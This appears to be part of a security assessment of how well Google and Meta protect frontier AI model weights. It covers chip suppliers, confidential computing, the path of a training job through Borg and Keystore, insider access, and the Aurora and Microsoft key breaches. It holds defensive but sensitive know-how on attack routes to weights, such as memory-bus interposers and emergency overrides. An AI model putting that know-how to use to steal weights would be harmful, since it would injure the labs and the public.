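The wiring around Titan is another weak point. Google's threat model includes attackers who put a device on the connection between the processor and the root of trust to capture the machine's decrypted credential. Google's remedy is to move the root of trust inside the larger chip, where no wire is exposed, using an open-source design called Caliptra. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (Google Cloud, 2024) lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to check. Google Cloud doesn't break this down by TPU generation, so an assessor can't assume that a particular training machine has Caliptra.

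### The suppliers behind a TPU

Google's design of its own AI chip could tempt an assessor to cross out every outside supplier. The press coverage of the eighth TPU generation, which Google announced in April 2026, shows why that would be a mistake. Google split this generation into the TPU 8t for large-scale training and the TPU 8i for inference, meaning running finished models. The 8t has at least these suppliers:

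- Broadcom is the design partner. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports that it co-designed the 8t, while MediaTek is said to lead on the 8i. Broadcom had been Google's only such partner since 2015, according to Tom's Hardware.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip. Tom's Hardware and heise online disagree about which of its production processes Google uses, but that doesn't change the list.
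- Memory makers supply the stacks of fast memory beside the chip, which hold weights during training. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all memory of this kind.
- Arm supplies the processor core designs. Every group of TPUs needs an ordinary host processor to feed it work, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents this generation as the first in which both chips run with Google's own processor, Axion. But James (2026), in *Arm Axion Heads Google's 8th-Gen TPUs as Cloud Pivots to Agentic AI*, notes that Axion uses Arm's Neoverse designs.

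Google also designs its server boards, and Google Cloud says it vets the makers of other components, but it has not published their names.

These suppliers pose different risks. TSMC handles the chip's complete layout, and a change there would be very hard to detect but also very hard to make without breaking something. Memory chips hold weights but have no network connection of their own, so a sabotaged one couldn't send data out by itself. An attacker would probably find it easier to work through a vendor that sends firmware updates for years than through a factory, since every update is another opportunity.

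The list also depends on the TPU generation. ServeTheHome reports that TPU machines used x86 host processors before Axion, and Intel and AMD make nearly all of those. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8t as "coming soon", while the previous generation, Ironwood, was already available to customers. Google may well use new chips itself before it sells them. Even so, models it trained in 2026 probably spent time on machines with an Intel or AMD processor. A single copy of the weights on an older machine adds that machine's suppliers to the trusted computing base.

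Google doesn't have to trust Nvidia when it trains on its own accelerator, the TPU. A lab that trains on Nvidia's GPUs has to trust Nvidia's chip design, the firmware on the GPU, and the driver that connects it to the operating system, along with every update to them. On a TPU, Google presumably controls the equivalent code. This reduces what Google has to trust, but it still relies on TSMC and the memory makers, which Nvidia also uses. In place of Nvidia, it has to trust Broadcom, which helps design the TPU but has no obvious reason to send code to a running machine.

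An in-house lab can also have a say in chip design, an advantage that a list of suppliers wouldn't show. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports Google's statement that it has designed its TPUs with Google DeepMind. A lab involved in the design can ask for security features years before the chip exists.

### Meta's machines

Meta has trained its best-known models on Nvidia GPUs, and it also buys AMD's accelerators. It first used its own chip family, MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), for the ranking and recommendation systems behind Meta's feeds and advertising. There is no public sign that Meta has trained a frontier model on MTIA alone.

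Meta most likely has to trust Nvidia with its most valuable weights, even though it owns its data centers. Google avoids this dependence on Nvidia.

Meta controls more of the server than a typical buyer does. It designs many of its own servers and publishes designs through the Open Compute Project, an industry group it helped found in 2011. It also developed OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers. Meta can therefore choose the parts on the board and read code that most customers have to trust without reading. It can avoid trusting a server manufacturer's designers, but the accelerator, the host processor and their firmware still come from other firms.

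Meta has published much less than Google about what its machines check at start-up and what they must show before they join its network. It may have controls as good as Titan's. An assessor without access to Meta's engineers should write "not disclosed" rather than "absent".

MTIA, Meta's in-house chip, could eventually reduce the number of outside suppliers Meta must trust, as the TPU does for Google. TSMC makes the chips and the press has long named Broadcom as the design partner, so Meta's remaining suppliers would be similar to Google's.

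| Part | Google, TPU 8t | Google, TPU 8tx (confidential version) | Meta, Nvidia or AMD accelerators | Meta, MTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Google and Broadcom | Same chip as 8t | Nvidia or AMD | Meta, reportedly with Broadcom |
| Accelerator manufacture | TSMC | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | TSMC |
| Accelerator firmware and driver | Google, presumably | Google, presumably | Nvidia or AMD | Meta, presumably |
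| Host processor | Google, with Arm's core designs | AMD | Nvidia, AMD or Intel | Outside vendor, varies |
| Server board | Google | Google, presumably | Meta or the accelerator's vendor | Meta, presumably |
| Start-up root of trust | Google's Titan | Google's Titan, presumably | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed in detail |

The TPUs that Meta rents need a separate entry because Meta must trust Google, instead of Nvidia, to design the chips and write the firmware.

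### Count privileged code, not brands

Counting the names in the table would give a poor measure of risk, because some suppliers' products have much more access to the server than others. Nvidia supplies firmware on the GPU and a driver that runs inside the kernel with full control of the server, while the fan maker's product can't read memory. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a GPU check that covers the driver as well as the device.

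For each component, the useful test is whether its code can read the memory that holds the weights, or change other code that can. Most servers have at least these candidates:

- the boot firmware and the processor's microcode (low-level instructions that its maker can update)
- the management controller's firmware
- the kernel, and the hypervisor if there is one (the software that divides a machine into virtual machines)
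- the accelerator's firmware and driver
- the firmware on network cards and disk drives

A company can take some of these components off the list without changing suppliers. Google encrypts data before it reaches a disk, so malicious disk firmware would have access only to the encrypted version. Its servers also use a memory-management unit that restricts which parts of memory an attached device can read, limiting what a malicious card could steal. A company that does this well can buy from more vendors than another company and still need to trust fewer of them.

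The security of traffic between accelerators, which may be exempt from Google's usual encryption, is harder to judge. Google Cloud says in its account of Titanium that some machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms". That suggests the traffic has some protection, but outsiders can't assess a mechanism that Google hasn't described.

### What confidential computing hides, and from whom

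Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt it in memory to work on it. Anyone who controls the kernel or hypervisor can read it there. Confidential computing is hardware isolation meant to close that gap. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor creates an isolated environment for a program and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
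2. The hypervisor can start or stop the program, but sees only encrypted memory.
3. The hardware signs an attestation of the code in the environment.
4. A verifier, a separate system that the data's owner trusts, checks the attestation.
5. Only then does the program receive the key to the sensitive data, which could be model weights.

An AI model also needs an accelerator, so the protection has to cover that chip and the connection to it. Google Cloud rents machines that do this with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD processors, and says the machines encrypt data between the two.

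If all this works, the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the administrators behind them are no longer part of the trusted computing base. The chip vendors become more important, because the scheme depends on their hardware and signatures. When the security firm CENSUS tested Nvidia's H100 GPUs in this mode on Google Cloud, it relied on Intel's and Nvidia's own attestation services to check their chips.

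Confidential computing also doesn't protect against the code running inside the environment. An engineer who is allowed to change the training program can make it write the weights somewhere else, and the hardware will protect the program while it does so.

Physical attacks are the other large gap. Memory encryption helps against a thief who freezes a memory module and reads it elsewhere, but it helps less against someone who attaches a device to a running machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential systems by using equipment costing under $1,000 on the memory wiring. An attacker with these keys can forge attestations. Intel and AMD don't claim that their products stop such attacks. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents a virtual machine, but an intelligence agency, the kind of attacker considered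 at SL4 or SL5, could bribe a technician to install the device.

### Which accelerators offer it

Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, as do AMD's server processors. That doesn't mean AMD's accelerators support it, so an assessor has to check the accelerators model by model. Meta doesn't appear to have claimed support for its MTIA chips.

Google has moved its TPUs partway towards confidential computing. When it described Titanium in 2024, it mentioned confidential computing for data on CPUs and GPUs but not TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) introduced a service that runs Gemini on users' private data so that Google can't see it. For Trillium, the sixth generation, and later TPUs, the service uses what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", with security "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the usual name for the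 isolated environment). Only attested programs run there, and administrators can't log in. The service's CPUs use AMD's version of a TEE. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, included the TPU platform in its review but not the AMD one.

Google built this system to protect users' data, but the same machines must also hold Gemini's weights to answer users' questions. So by Google's account, it can already run a finished model on TPUs without giving administrators access to the machines' contents.

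In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential system for customers. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* reports Google's claims that it protects data and model weights during processing with almost no loss of performance. On its TPU page, Google Cloud described the 8tx as suited to secure inference and "small-scale training" and listed it as "coming soon". Google made no such security claim on that page for the 8t, its chip for large-scale training.

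The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but replaces Google's Axion processor with one from AMD, and Hardwareluxx's *Google erweitert TPU-Portfolio* links that swap to support for confidential computing. The swap is awkward because Axion had just let Google drop its outside processor vendor, and the confidential version brings one back in the part of the machine that has to guard the secrets. It makes the system safer overall but adds a supplier, which may be a good trade if Google worries more about its own administrators than about AMD.

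Neither Google nor Meta says publicly that it trains its frontier models under confidential computing. A Google Cloud talk in the program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described using confidential computing to train proprietary models on CPUs and GPUs, but it sounds like a pitch to customers and didn't mention Gemini. Meta has described a system that isolates WhatsApp users' AI requests in hardware, but that system protects users' data while a finished model runs.

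One likely reason is scale, since a single 8t cluster can link 9,600 chips and every link would need protection. The companies may also see less need for confidential computing because it hides data from a machine's operator, and here the operator is the lab's own parent. But the parent's administrators still count as insiders, so an assessor should keep the kernel, the hypervisor and everyone who controls them on each company's list for its training machines until that company shows otherwise.

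## Follow a training job through the shared software platform

A complete list of a server's chips and firmware leaves out the software that decides what the server runs. At Google and Meta, that software also serves the rest of the company. An assessor can learn which parts of it the lab has to trust by following one training run from the engineer who submits it to the disks that store the result.

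Google has published enough to trace most of that route. But its security papers, most of them last updated in mid-2024, cover its infrastructure in general and deal mainly with users' data. They don't mention Google DeepMind or the training of Gemini, so at each step the assessor also has to ask whether a control applies to the training run.

### What Google has disclosed about Gemini's training

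Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its own TPUs in several data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). The paper is firmer evidence than the TPU shortages that researchers described to Bloomberg, but it covers an old model and doesn't identify the data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained a later model on several pods (groups of TPUs joined by fast direct links) of 8,960 TPUs each, again in more than one data center.

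The pods use data-parallel training, in which they work on different data and repeatedly combine their results. Each pod normally needs a complete copy of the weights, so during the run there are several copies in more than one building, and stealing any one of them would be enough to obtain the weights.

A single Python program directs all the chips. It relies on JAX, a library for numerical computing, and Pathways, Google's system for spreading one computation over many accelerators. Anyone who can change that program can control every chip in the run. Engineers can also run Python remotely on the machines that host the TPUs to monitor training and find faults. This access could probably also be used to read weights from memory, so an assessor should ask who has it and whether Google logs its use.

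### From an engineer's code to a running job

Production code at Google normally goes through several checks. According to Google, most changes need a second engineer's approval before they enter the company's main code repository. A locked-down build system then turns the source code into a program and signs a record of what went into it. The engineer packages the program and the files it needs into a container and submits it to Borg, which assigns work to Google's machines. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Borg handles more than 4 billion new containers a week, including those behind Search, Maps and YouTube.

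Google divides its machines into Borg cells, each with a central controller called Borg Prime. Before starting a job, Borg Prime uses an automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg to compare the job with a written policy for that service. The standard policy rejects programs that don't come from submitted code, which has usually been reviewed. It also rejects unreviewed settings, even if the engineer has permission to run jobs for the service. Another process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if one no longer meets the policy.

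These gates limit what a dishonest engineer, or a thief with one engineer's password, can do. The lab still has to trust the code repository, the build system, Borg Prime and the check, and it probably shares all of them with the rest of Google.

An assessor should read the exceptions most closely. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, which alerts both Google's central security team and the service's owners. Google doesn't review every change that outsiders make to the open-source code it imports. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. Google acknowledges that reviewing code before deployment doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code" and says it has "alternative controls" for that work, but it doesn't name them.

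A frontier training run doesn't fit neatly into these rules. Researchers change machine learning code often, which is a reason for the lighter treatment, but the run produces some of the most valuable data in the company. Google could reasonably use the full check for any job that accesses frontier weights and something lighter for small experiments, but its documents don't show whether it does.

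### How Borg places the job

Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, describe the next steps for TPUv4, the generation that trained Gemini Ultra. A TPUv4 pod has 4,096 chips in 64 blocks, which Google calls cubes. A large job starts like this:

1. The engineer asks for a number of TPUs in a particular arrangement, and Borg puts the request in a queue.
2. When the job's turn comes, Borg picks a set of cubes.
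3. A separate service, the Pod Manager, tells optical switches to turn tiny mirrors so that light passes between the chosen cubes.
4. Borg's agent on each machine, the borglet, creates a container and gives it access to that machine's TPUs.
5. A health check runs a small sample workload on the hardware.
6. A library inside the job sets up the routes between chips, and the training program starts.

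The borglet controls the machine's containers, so an attacker who took it over could probably reach whatever the job holds in memory. The same machines run a privileged monitoring program, and Google's maintenance systems can replace the machines' kernel and firmware. Start-up checks make this software harder to tamper with, but the lab has to trust the software itself.

The links between the chips are better protected from other users. Each job has sole use of its links, and the system clears leftover data from the link buffers before a new job can use them. The Pod Manager runs on dedicated servers that don't depend on Borg. So an intruder couldn't listen in on a training run just by starting a job in the same pod.

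A training job also moves between machines. Borg can shift work to make room for a larger job, and when hardware fails it reschedules the affected jobs, which then resume from a saved copy. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. An assessor who inspected only the machines where the run began would miss some that later held the weights.

Google doesn't explicitly say that Borg launched Gemini's training, but Borg very likely launched Gemini Ultra's. Gemini Ultra ran on TPUv4 with JAX and Pathways, and Zu and colleagues describe Borg's launch process as common to both. They also mention jobs that use almost a whole pod to train large language models. The inference is a little weaker for later TPU generations, which their paper doesn't cover.

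### Identity and keys

A running job has to read training data and save its results, so it needs to prove its identity to other services. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) explains how Google's jobs did this at the time. Borg first checked that whoever submitted the job was allowed to run work under the requested identity, then gave the job a certificate for that identity and a private key. When the job called another service, the two checked each other's certificates and encrypted the traffic between them. Borg replaced these certificates about every two days.

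The owner of a service can list which other services may call it and which of its functions they may use. A thief who controlled a Google Photos job would have a valid identity, but that identity shouldn't be on the list for DeepMind's storage. The lists don't stop someone who can run code as the training job itself, because that code runs under an identity the lists allow. The lab also has to trust the service that certifies the issuers, because every machine in Google's production and corporate networks relies on that service's public keys.

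Encryption keys add a further check when the job opens a stored file. Google describes the process for customers' content:

1. The storage system has already split the file into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypted each with its own key.
2. It keeps each chunk's key beside the chunk, encrypted with a second key that never leaves a central service called Keystore.
3. When a job asks for the file, the storage system checks that this job may read the chunk.
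4. Keystore checks that the storage system may use the second key, and decrypts the chunk's key.
5. The storage system decrypts the chunk and passes the contents to the job.

Someone who takes over an authorized job still gets the contents, since the system is working as designed.

Keystore runs on ordinary production machines, with thousands of copies worldwide. Google protects Keystore's keys with a root key held in a smaller service that runs on dedicated machines in each data center. Google keeps backups of the root key in physical safes that few employees can open. An attacker who controlled Keystore could read much more than model weights, so it is an attractive target that Google has a strong reason to guard.

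Google says it encrypts all the data it stores, which must include saved weights. It doesn't say whether those weights have a separate key in Keystore. By default, each storage service has one or more keys in Keystore for all the data it handles, so an assessor should ask which services can use the key that protects Gemini's weights.

### Traffic between chips, and the saved copies

*Gemma* (2024), a technical report on smaller models whose weights Google publishes, gives the clearest account of the traffic between chips. Google trained the larger of the two Gemma models on 16 pods of 256 chips each. It split the model and the data across the chips within each pod, and combined results between pods over the ordinary data-center network. According to the report, this follows the approach used for Gemini.

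The chips in a pod can read and write each other's memory without involving the main processors. Google's encrypted calls between services run on those processors, so they don't cover this traffic. Any protection has to come from the chips or the building's physical security. To exploit any gap in that protection, an attacker would need physical access to the links or control of a machine in the training run.

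Some traffic inside a data center is exempt from encryption, and that may include results passing between pods in the same data center. The exemption can't cover all of Gemini's traffic, because the training runs span several data centers, and Google Cloud says Google automatically encrypts service calls between data centers. It isn't clear whether the training traffic travels as such calls, though the natural reading of the rule is that it would be encrypted.

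Pods send each other updates to the weights, which are much less convenient for a thief than the saved copies of the weights. To work out the finished model, an eavesdropper would need a starting copy and, in general, every later update.

Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other state from which they can resume. Google found that saving checkpoints to storage was too slow to keep a run as large as Gemini Ultra's productive, so it kept spare copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines and recovered from those. Google presumably still saves checkpoints to storage, since it has to test the model and eventually run it for users.

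Checkpoints from the last week of training may be nearly as good as the final model, so RAND's warning about a forgotten second copy applies to all of them, including backups. An assessor would want to know how many Google keeps, for how long, and which jobs can read them. Google hasn't published any of this for Gemini.

### Neighbors on the platform

A platform is multi-tenant when it serves several users who don't fully trust one another. Google's design overview uses the term for the company's infrastructure, which holds both Google's data and customers' data. Borg also runs the virtual machines that cloud customers rent.

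A hostile program on the same machine could exploit a flaw in the kernel to take over the machine, or infer secrets from the timing of a shared processor. By default, Borg separates containers with ordinary operating-system boundaries, which Google acknowledges are weaker than the boundaries between virtual machines. Borg adds stronger isolation for programs that handle untrusted input or customers' code.

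Google also sorts jobs into four classes and tries to keep them apart. Foundational jobs, such as the identity service, run on dedicated machines. Sensitive jobs, including those with access to user data, run on production machines. Unhardened jobs, including any that run untrusted code without adequate isolation, can run only on development machines. Hardened jobs have passed the check on their code or run in a sandbox (a restricted environment), and Google fills spare capacity on both production and development machines with them.

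Google doesn't say which class Gemini's training belongs to. "Sensitive" would fit the value of the weights, but Google's definition refers to data such as that of users or customers, and experimental machine learning code might end up on development machines beside unhardened jobs. An assessor should ask Google rather than assume a class, because the class affects which other jobs may share the training job's machines.

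A large training run avoids most of this risk by filling whole machines. Smaller jobs that load the same weights, such as checkpoint tests, may not fill whole machines. Even the large run shares Borg, the identity system and Keystore with everyone else in its part of the fleet, so an attacker could use someone else's job to attack the run through those systems without being on the same machine.

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scheduler that allocates TPUs to Google's internal machine learning work, including training, bulk processing and answering users' requests. That supports the idea that DeepMind shares a pool of TPUs with other Google teams. It doesn't show that cloud customers' TPU jobs run in the same pool, and the paper's separate treatment of "internal" work may mean that they don't.

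### The same journey at Meta

Meta's engineers have written detailed papers about scheduling and storage but much less about security. Meta is more open than Google about which systems its lab used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of language models, names them.

Meta trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 largely on its Research SuperCluster, which it built for AI research. When Meta announced the cluster in 2022, it said the machine had no direct connection to the internet, exchanged traffic only with Meta's production data centers, and kept data encrypted from storage to the GPUs. Meta built these protections so that researchers could train on users' data, but the same protections would have made model weights harder to steal.

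For Llama 3, Meta moved from a fairly isolated, single-purpose system for its lab to its production clusters, which are closer to the rest of the company, citing reliability at larger scale. Because Meta published the Llama 3 weights, secrecy was less pressing than it would be for a closed model, so an assessor can't tell from this choice where Meta trains a closed model.

A system called MAST schedules Meta's training jobs. Choudhury and colleagues (2024) explain that Meta's engineers used to choose a region themselves, and many chose the same ones. In the most overloaded region, demand for GPUs from high-priority jobs was 2.63 times the supply. MAST now chooses the region for both the job and its data, which brought that ratio down to 0.98. An attacker who controlled MAST could therefore start jobs and place data in every region it covers. An assessor who wants to know where a job ran has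 to ask the scheduler's owners rather than the engineer.

Twine is Meta's general system for running containers, roughly equivalent to Borg. Tang and colleagues (2020) describe how Meta used it to replace individual teams' pools of machines with a large shared fleet. They designed one Twine control system to manage up to a million machines across a region, while a Borg cell has tens of thousands. Fewer control systems are easier to inspect, but a break-in at one could affect more machines.

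Meta saved Llama 3's checkpoints to Tectonic, its general-purpose file system, which had 240 petabytes of space on 7,500 servers for them. Pan and colleagues (2021) describe Tectonic as shared by teams whose data used to be in separate systems. An authorization service issues a token that names the file a user may open, and each layer of Tectonic checks the token before it responds. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a portable drive, so one employee with a valid token could carry a copy out of the building if nothing else stopped them.

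Meta's services also prove their identity to one another. *Scaling Backend Authentication at Facebook* (Lewi et al., 2018) describes how they do this with certificates and a faster system of secret-key tokens. Neither the paper nor Meta's reports on Llama show which identities could read the checkpoints.

| Step | Google's main safeguard | Does it cover Gemini's training? | Meta's closest published equivalent |
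|---|---|---|---|
| Check the code before launch | Binary Authorization for Borg | Unknown, since machine learning code may get other controls | No comparably detailed account |
| Place the job | Borg's controls on who may run what | Almost certainly | MAST, which Meta names for Llama 3 |
| Prove identity | Certificates from Borg, access lists | Very likely, if Borg runs the job | Certificates and tokens, described in 2018 |
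| Unlock and store data | Keystore and encrypted storage | General statement covers it; separate keys unknown | Tectonic's tokens, which Llama 3 probably used; key management not disclosed |
| Exchange traffic between chips | Exclusive links; encryption between data centers | Links very likely; encryption probable between sites | A separate network for GPU traffic; encryption not disclosed |
| Keep other users away | Four classes of job, separate machine pools | Class unknown | Not disclosed for training jobs |

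Meta's papers describe its own infrastructure, so the assessor has to use the supplier's documents to trace the job again on machines that Meta rents.

### Operation Aurora

Two break-ins at very large companies show how a shared platform can fail. Neither was an attempt to steal AI models, as far as anyone has reported.

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month and that the attackers had stolen some of its intellectual property. They had also tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora and traced it to a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Google found that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted.

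The New York Times reported in April 2010, citing a person with knowledge of the investigation, that the break-in began when a Google employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message. The attackers moved from that computer to those of developers at Google's headquarters, and from there into a software repository. They took code for the system that let users and employees log in to Google's services with one password. Google said that only two Gmail accounts appeared to have been accessed, and that the attackers hadn't seen the contents of messages.

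Google's best-known response was BeyondCorp, a redesign of how its employees get access to internal systems. Companies used to trust computers inside the office network, so an attacker who took over one could more easily reach others. Under BeyondCorp, being on the network grants little access. Google decides on each request based on the employee, the condition of their device and the application they want, and it requires physical security keys for logins.

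Aurora is a warning for an in-house lab because the attackers got from one employee's computer to code that the whole company depended on. DeepMind's staff probably use the same login system and much of the same internal software as their colleagues in advertising or Maps, so a mistake in a distant office could affect them. A lab with its own data center would still have been vulnerable to this attack, since the attackers came in through office computers.

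The case is weak evidence about Google's current defenses, which reflect more than fifteen years of work since then. It also doesn't show that large companies with shared platforms are easier to steal from than small ones, because the attackers chose large targets and a small lab using the same browser might not have noticed a similar attack.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It didn't need their passwords because it had a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, and anyone with such a key can forge proof that a user has already logged in.

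The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Microsoft should have retired it years earlier, but it had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage. A flaw in how Microsoft's business email service checked tokens also let the service accept ones signed with the consumer key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had suggested that the key leaked through a crash report. Microsoft later found no evidence for this but left the explanation uncorrected for months, which the board criticized. The board also noted that Microsoft had let a compromised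 laptop from a newly acquired company connect to its corporate network in 2021.

The jump from consumer accounts to business email is the worrying part for an in-house lab. The two products had different customers and risks, but they shared enough of an identity system that a failure in one gave access to the other. An assessor should look for a similar connection between a lab's storage and the identity systems for unrelated services. Separate keys help only if each service rejects keys meant for the others.

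Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had noticed unusual activity in logs that it paid extra to receive. An in-house lab would depend more on its parent company to notice an intrusion, unless the lab keeps and reads its own logs.

Still, the forged tokens gave access to mailboxes, and nobody has shown that they could have reached a training cluster. One company's neglect of its keys also isn't evidence that Google or Meta neglects theirs. According to the board's report, Google has rebuilt its identity system since Aurora to replace keys automatically where possible and record the tokens it issues, which makes forged ones easier to reject. An independent lab that rents from Microsoft has to trust Microsoft's platform too, so the exposure doesn't come from being owned by a hyperscaler.

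### More to trust, and more people testing it

A system built only to train models could leave out much of the software Google's training job passes through. Its scheduler would handle a few large jobs instead of billions of containers. It wouldn't need consumer logins or isolation for cloud customers' programs, and it would have fewer emergency overrides because nobody would need them to restore services such as Maps.

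But the shared platform gets security work that a lab would struggle to buy. Google Cloud says Google's security staff respond to incidents around the clock, and that the company pays outsiders who report flaws and stages attacks on its own systems. Google also has Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. A small group maintains the encryption code for the whole company, so other teams don't write their own. Few independent labs have specialists for each of these jobs.

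The earlier calculation shows how this can outweigh size. Suppose a single-purpose system has 20 parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a shared platform has 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one part fails is 18% for the small system and 10% for the large one. With five times as many parts, the shared platform is less likely to have a failure if each part's chance of failing is less than roughly a fifth as high. Nobody has published failure rates that would show whether it is, and the calculation ignores the extra effort attackers put into a platform that holds billions of people's data.

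The advantage is probably strongest for the parts of the platform that everyone uses. A flaw in Keystore or in Google's certificates would affect Gmail, so many people have reason to find it. The code that directs a training run has fewer users. Outsiders can study JAX, which is open source, but they can't test Google's internal launch tools or the remote access that its engineers have to training machines. A lab inside Google may therefore have excellent protection for its stored weights but more ordinary protection for them during training.

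A company can also keep the shared platform but give the lab its own identities, keys and pool of machines. Google already does this for its identity services. It says that their isolated machines cost little because such services are small, but that several large pools could waste significant capacity. Moving a machine between pools means clearing its work, restarting it and checking its firmware again. A training fleet is very large, and idle TPUs are expensive at a company whose researchers already compete for them, so the pressure to share machines will be strongest in the training fleet, where separation would protect the most valuable weights.

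## Count the people who could reach the weights

People run the scheduler, the key service and the machines that a training job passes through. Giving the lab its own systems helps less if the same administrators run both the lab's systems and the parent company's. An assessor can check how much the separation helps by counting everyone who could copy the weights, whichever team or company employs them. The parent company's size is a poor substitute for that count, because Alphabet has about 190,000 employees and presumably nearly all of them have no way to reach Gemini's weights.

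### How to count

The count starts from the copies of the weights, including checkpoints and backups. For each copy, the assessor lists everyone who can do at least one of these things:

- open the copy with their own account
- give themselves or somebody else permission to open it
- change code that handles the copy
- touch the machine or disk that holds it

The second item is easy to overlook because an engineer who can edit the list of people allowed to read checkpoints may not be on that list. They could add themselves to it within a minute.

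The assessor then splits the list into people who could steal the weights alone and people who would need someone else's approval first. An alarm that goes off after the theft makes stealing riskier, but anyone who could still do it alone stays in the first group. The size of that group also indicates how exposed the company is to outsiders, because an attacker who takes over an employee's laptop can usually do whatever that employee could do alone.

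| Group | Usual route to the weights | Can act alone if | Needs a second person if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Load checkpoints for experiments | Their account can copy weights to storage they control | Only reviewed programs can open the weights |
| Platform engineers | Run the scheduler, storage, keys and operating systems | They can log in to a running machine or override a check | A colleague must approve the login or override |
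| Security administrators | Grant access and keep the logs | They can grant access to themselves | Another team approves grants and holds the logs |
| Data center staff, including contracted technicians | Handle machines and disks | They also have a login, or can work unobserved on a running machine | They have no login and work in pairs |
| Suppliers and partners | Send updates, or hold copies of their own | Their updates install automatically, or they have the weights | The company reviews updates and keeps the weights itself |

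The last row deserves more attention because both leaks RAND mentioned seem to have started there. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

The risk of theft depends partly on whether people can copy the weights alone or need a partner. Suppose 1,000 people can each copy them alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 9.5%. If each needs a partner from the same group, a theft takes at least two willing people, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. Nobody has published the real odds, and the second figure is optimistic because people may not decide to steal independently. A thief can recruit a colleague, or find one who approves requests without reading them.

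### Two people, and two kinds of access

Google calls its version of this rule multi-party authorization. An engineer who wants to do something sensitive must first get approval from another authorized engineer. According to Google Cloud, the system that manages employees' access to services supports approval chains and notifies people about requests. Google also tries to reduce the number of people who need powerful access by automating tasks that once required an administrator and giving engineers debugging tools that don't expose sensitive data. It monitors the remaining administrators.

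Google's wording leaves a lot open. Its security policy "can" enforce multi-party authorization, and Google requires two people for "certain sensitive actions", but its overview doesn't list those actions. Copying a frontier model's weights ought to be one of them. Google has promised further measures against insider threats in its safety framework, and an assessor should check those too.

The emergency override in Google's deployment check alerts other people but doesn't wait for their approval. If it works for jobs that can read DeepMind's checkpoints, everyone who can use it belongs in the "alone" column. Requiring a second person's approval would shrink that column, but it could also delay repairs during an outage, which is presumably why Google allows the override.

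*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, says the second person approving a request needs enough context to judge it and must feel able to refuse, which is hard if the request comes from their manager. It also suggests asking for approval from a separate device, such as a phone, so that an attacker who controls an engineer's workstation can't approve their own request.

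Google also separates physical from remote access. A technician who pulls out a disk gets encrypted data, and an engineer working remotely can't attach a device to a server's memory wiring. Each would need the other's help or a way around the encryption, such as the memory attack on Intel's and AMD's chips. Google says it gives technicians access to locked racks only for a valid reason and a limited time. It also says its systems raise an alert when something unexpected happens in what it calls the physical-to-logical space, which runs from a person within arm's reach of a server to the software running on it.

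An assessor should look for people who have both kinds of access, such as on-site engineers who repair both software and hardware. Google has long said that fewer than 1% of its employees will ever enter one of its data centers, or at most about 1,900 people today. That figure may leave out the contractors who guard buildings or replace parts. Google's definition of insider risk includes contractors, business partners and former employees, so an assessor has good reason to count them too.

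### Looking for the same rules at Meta

Meta has published less about who can do what. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, described how its engineers logged in to servers. Each engineer received a temporary certificate listing the groups of machines they could control, and the logs recorded who had used it. That limited the damage one engineer could do, but the article didn't mention approval by a second person. One permission in its examples was named "root-everywhere", and anyone with such a permission today would belong in the "alone" column. A ten-year-old article is weak evidence about Meta's current rules, so an assessor would have to ask whether Meta requires two people to open the weights of a closed model.

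The other public evidence about Meta's insiders concerns users' data. *An Ugly Truth* (2021), by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reported that Facebook fired 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for abusing their access to users' data. More than 16,000 employees had such access at the time. Facebook said it had strengthened its training and detection since then.

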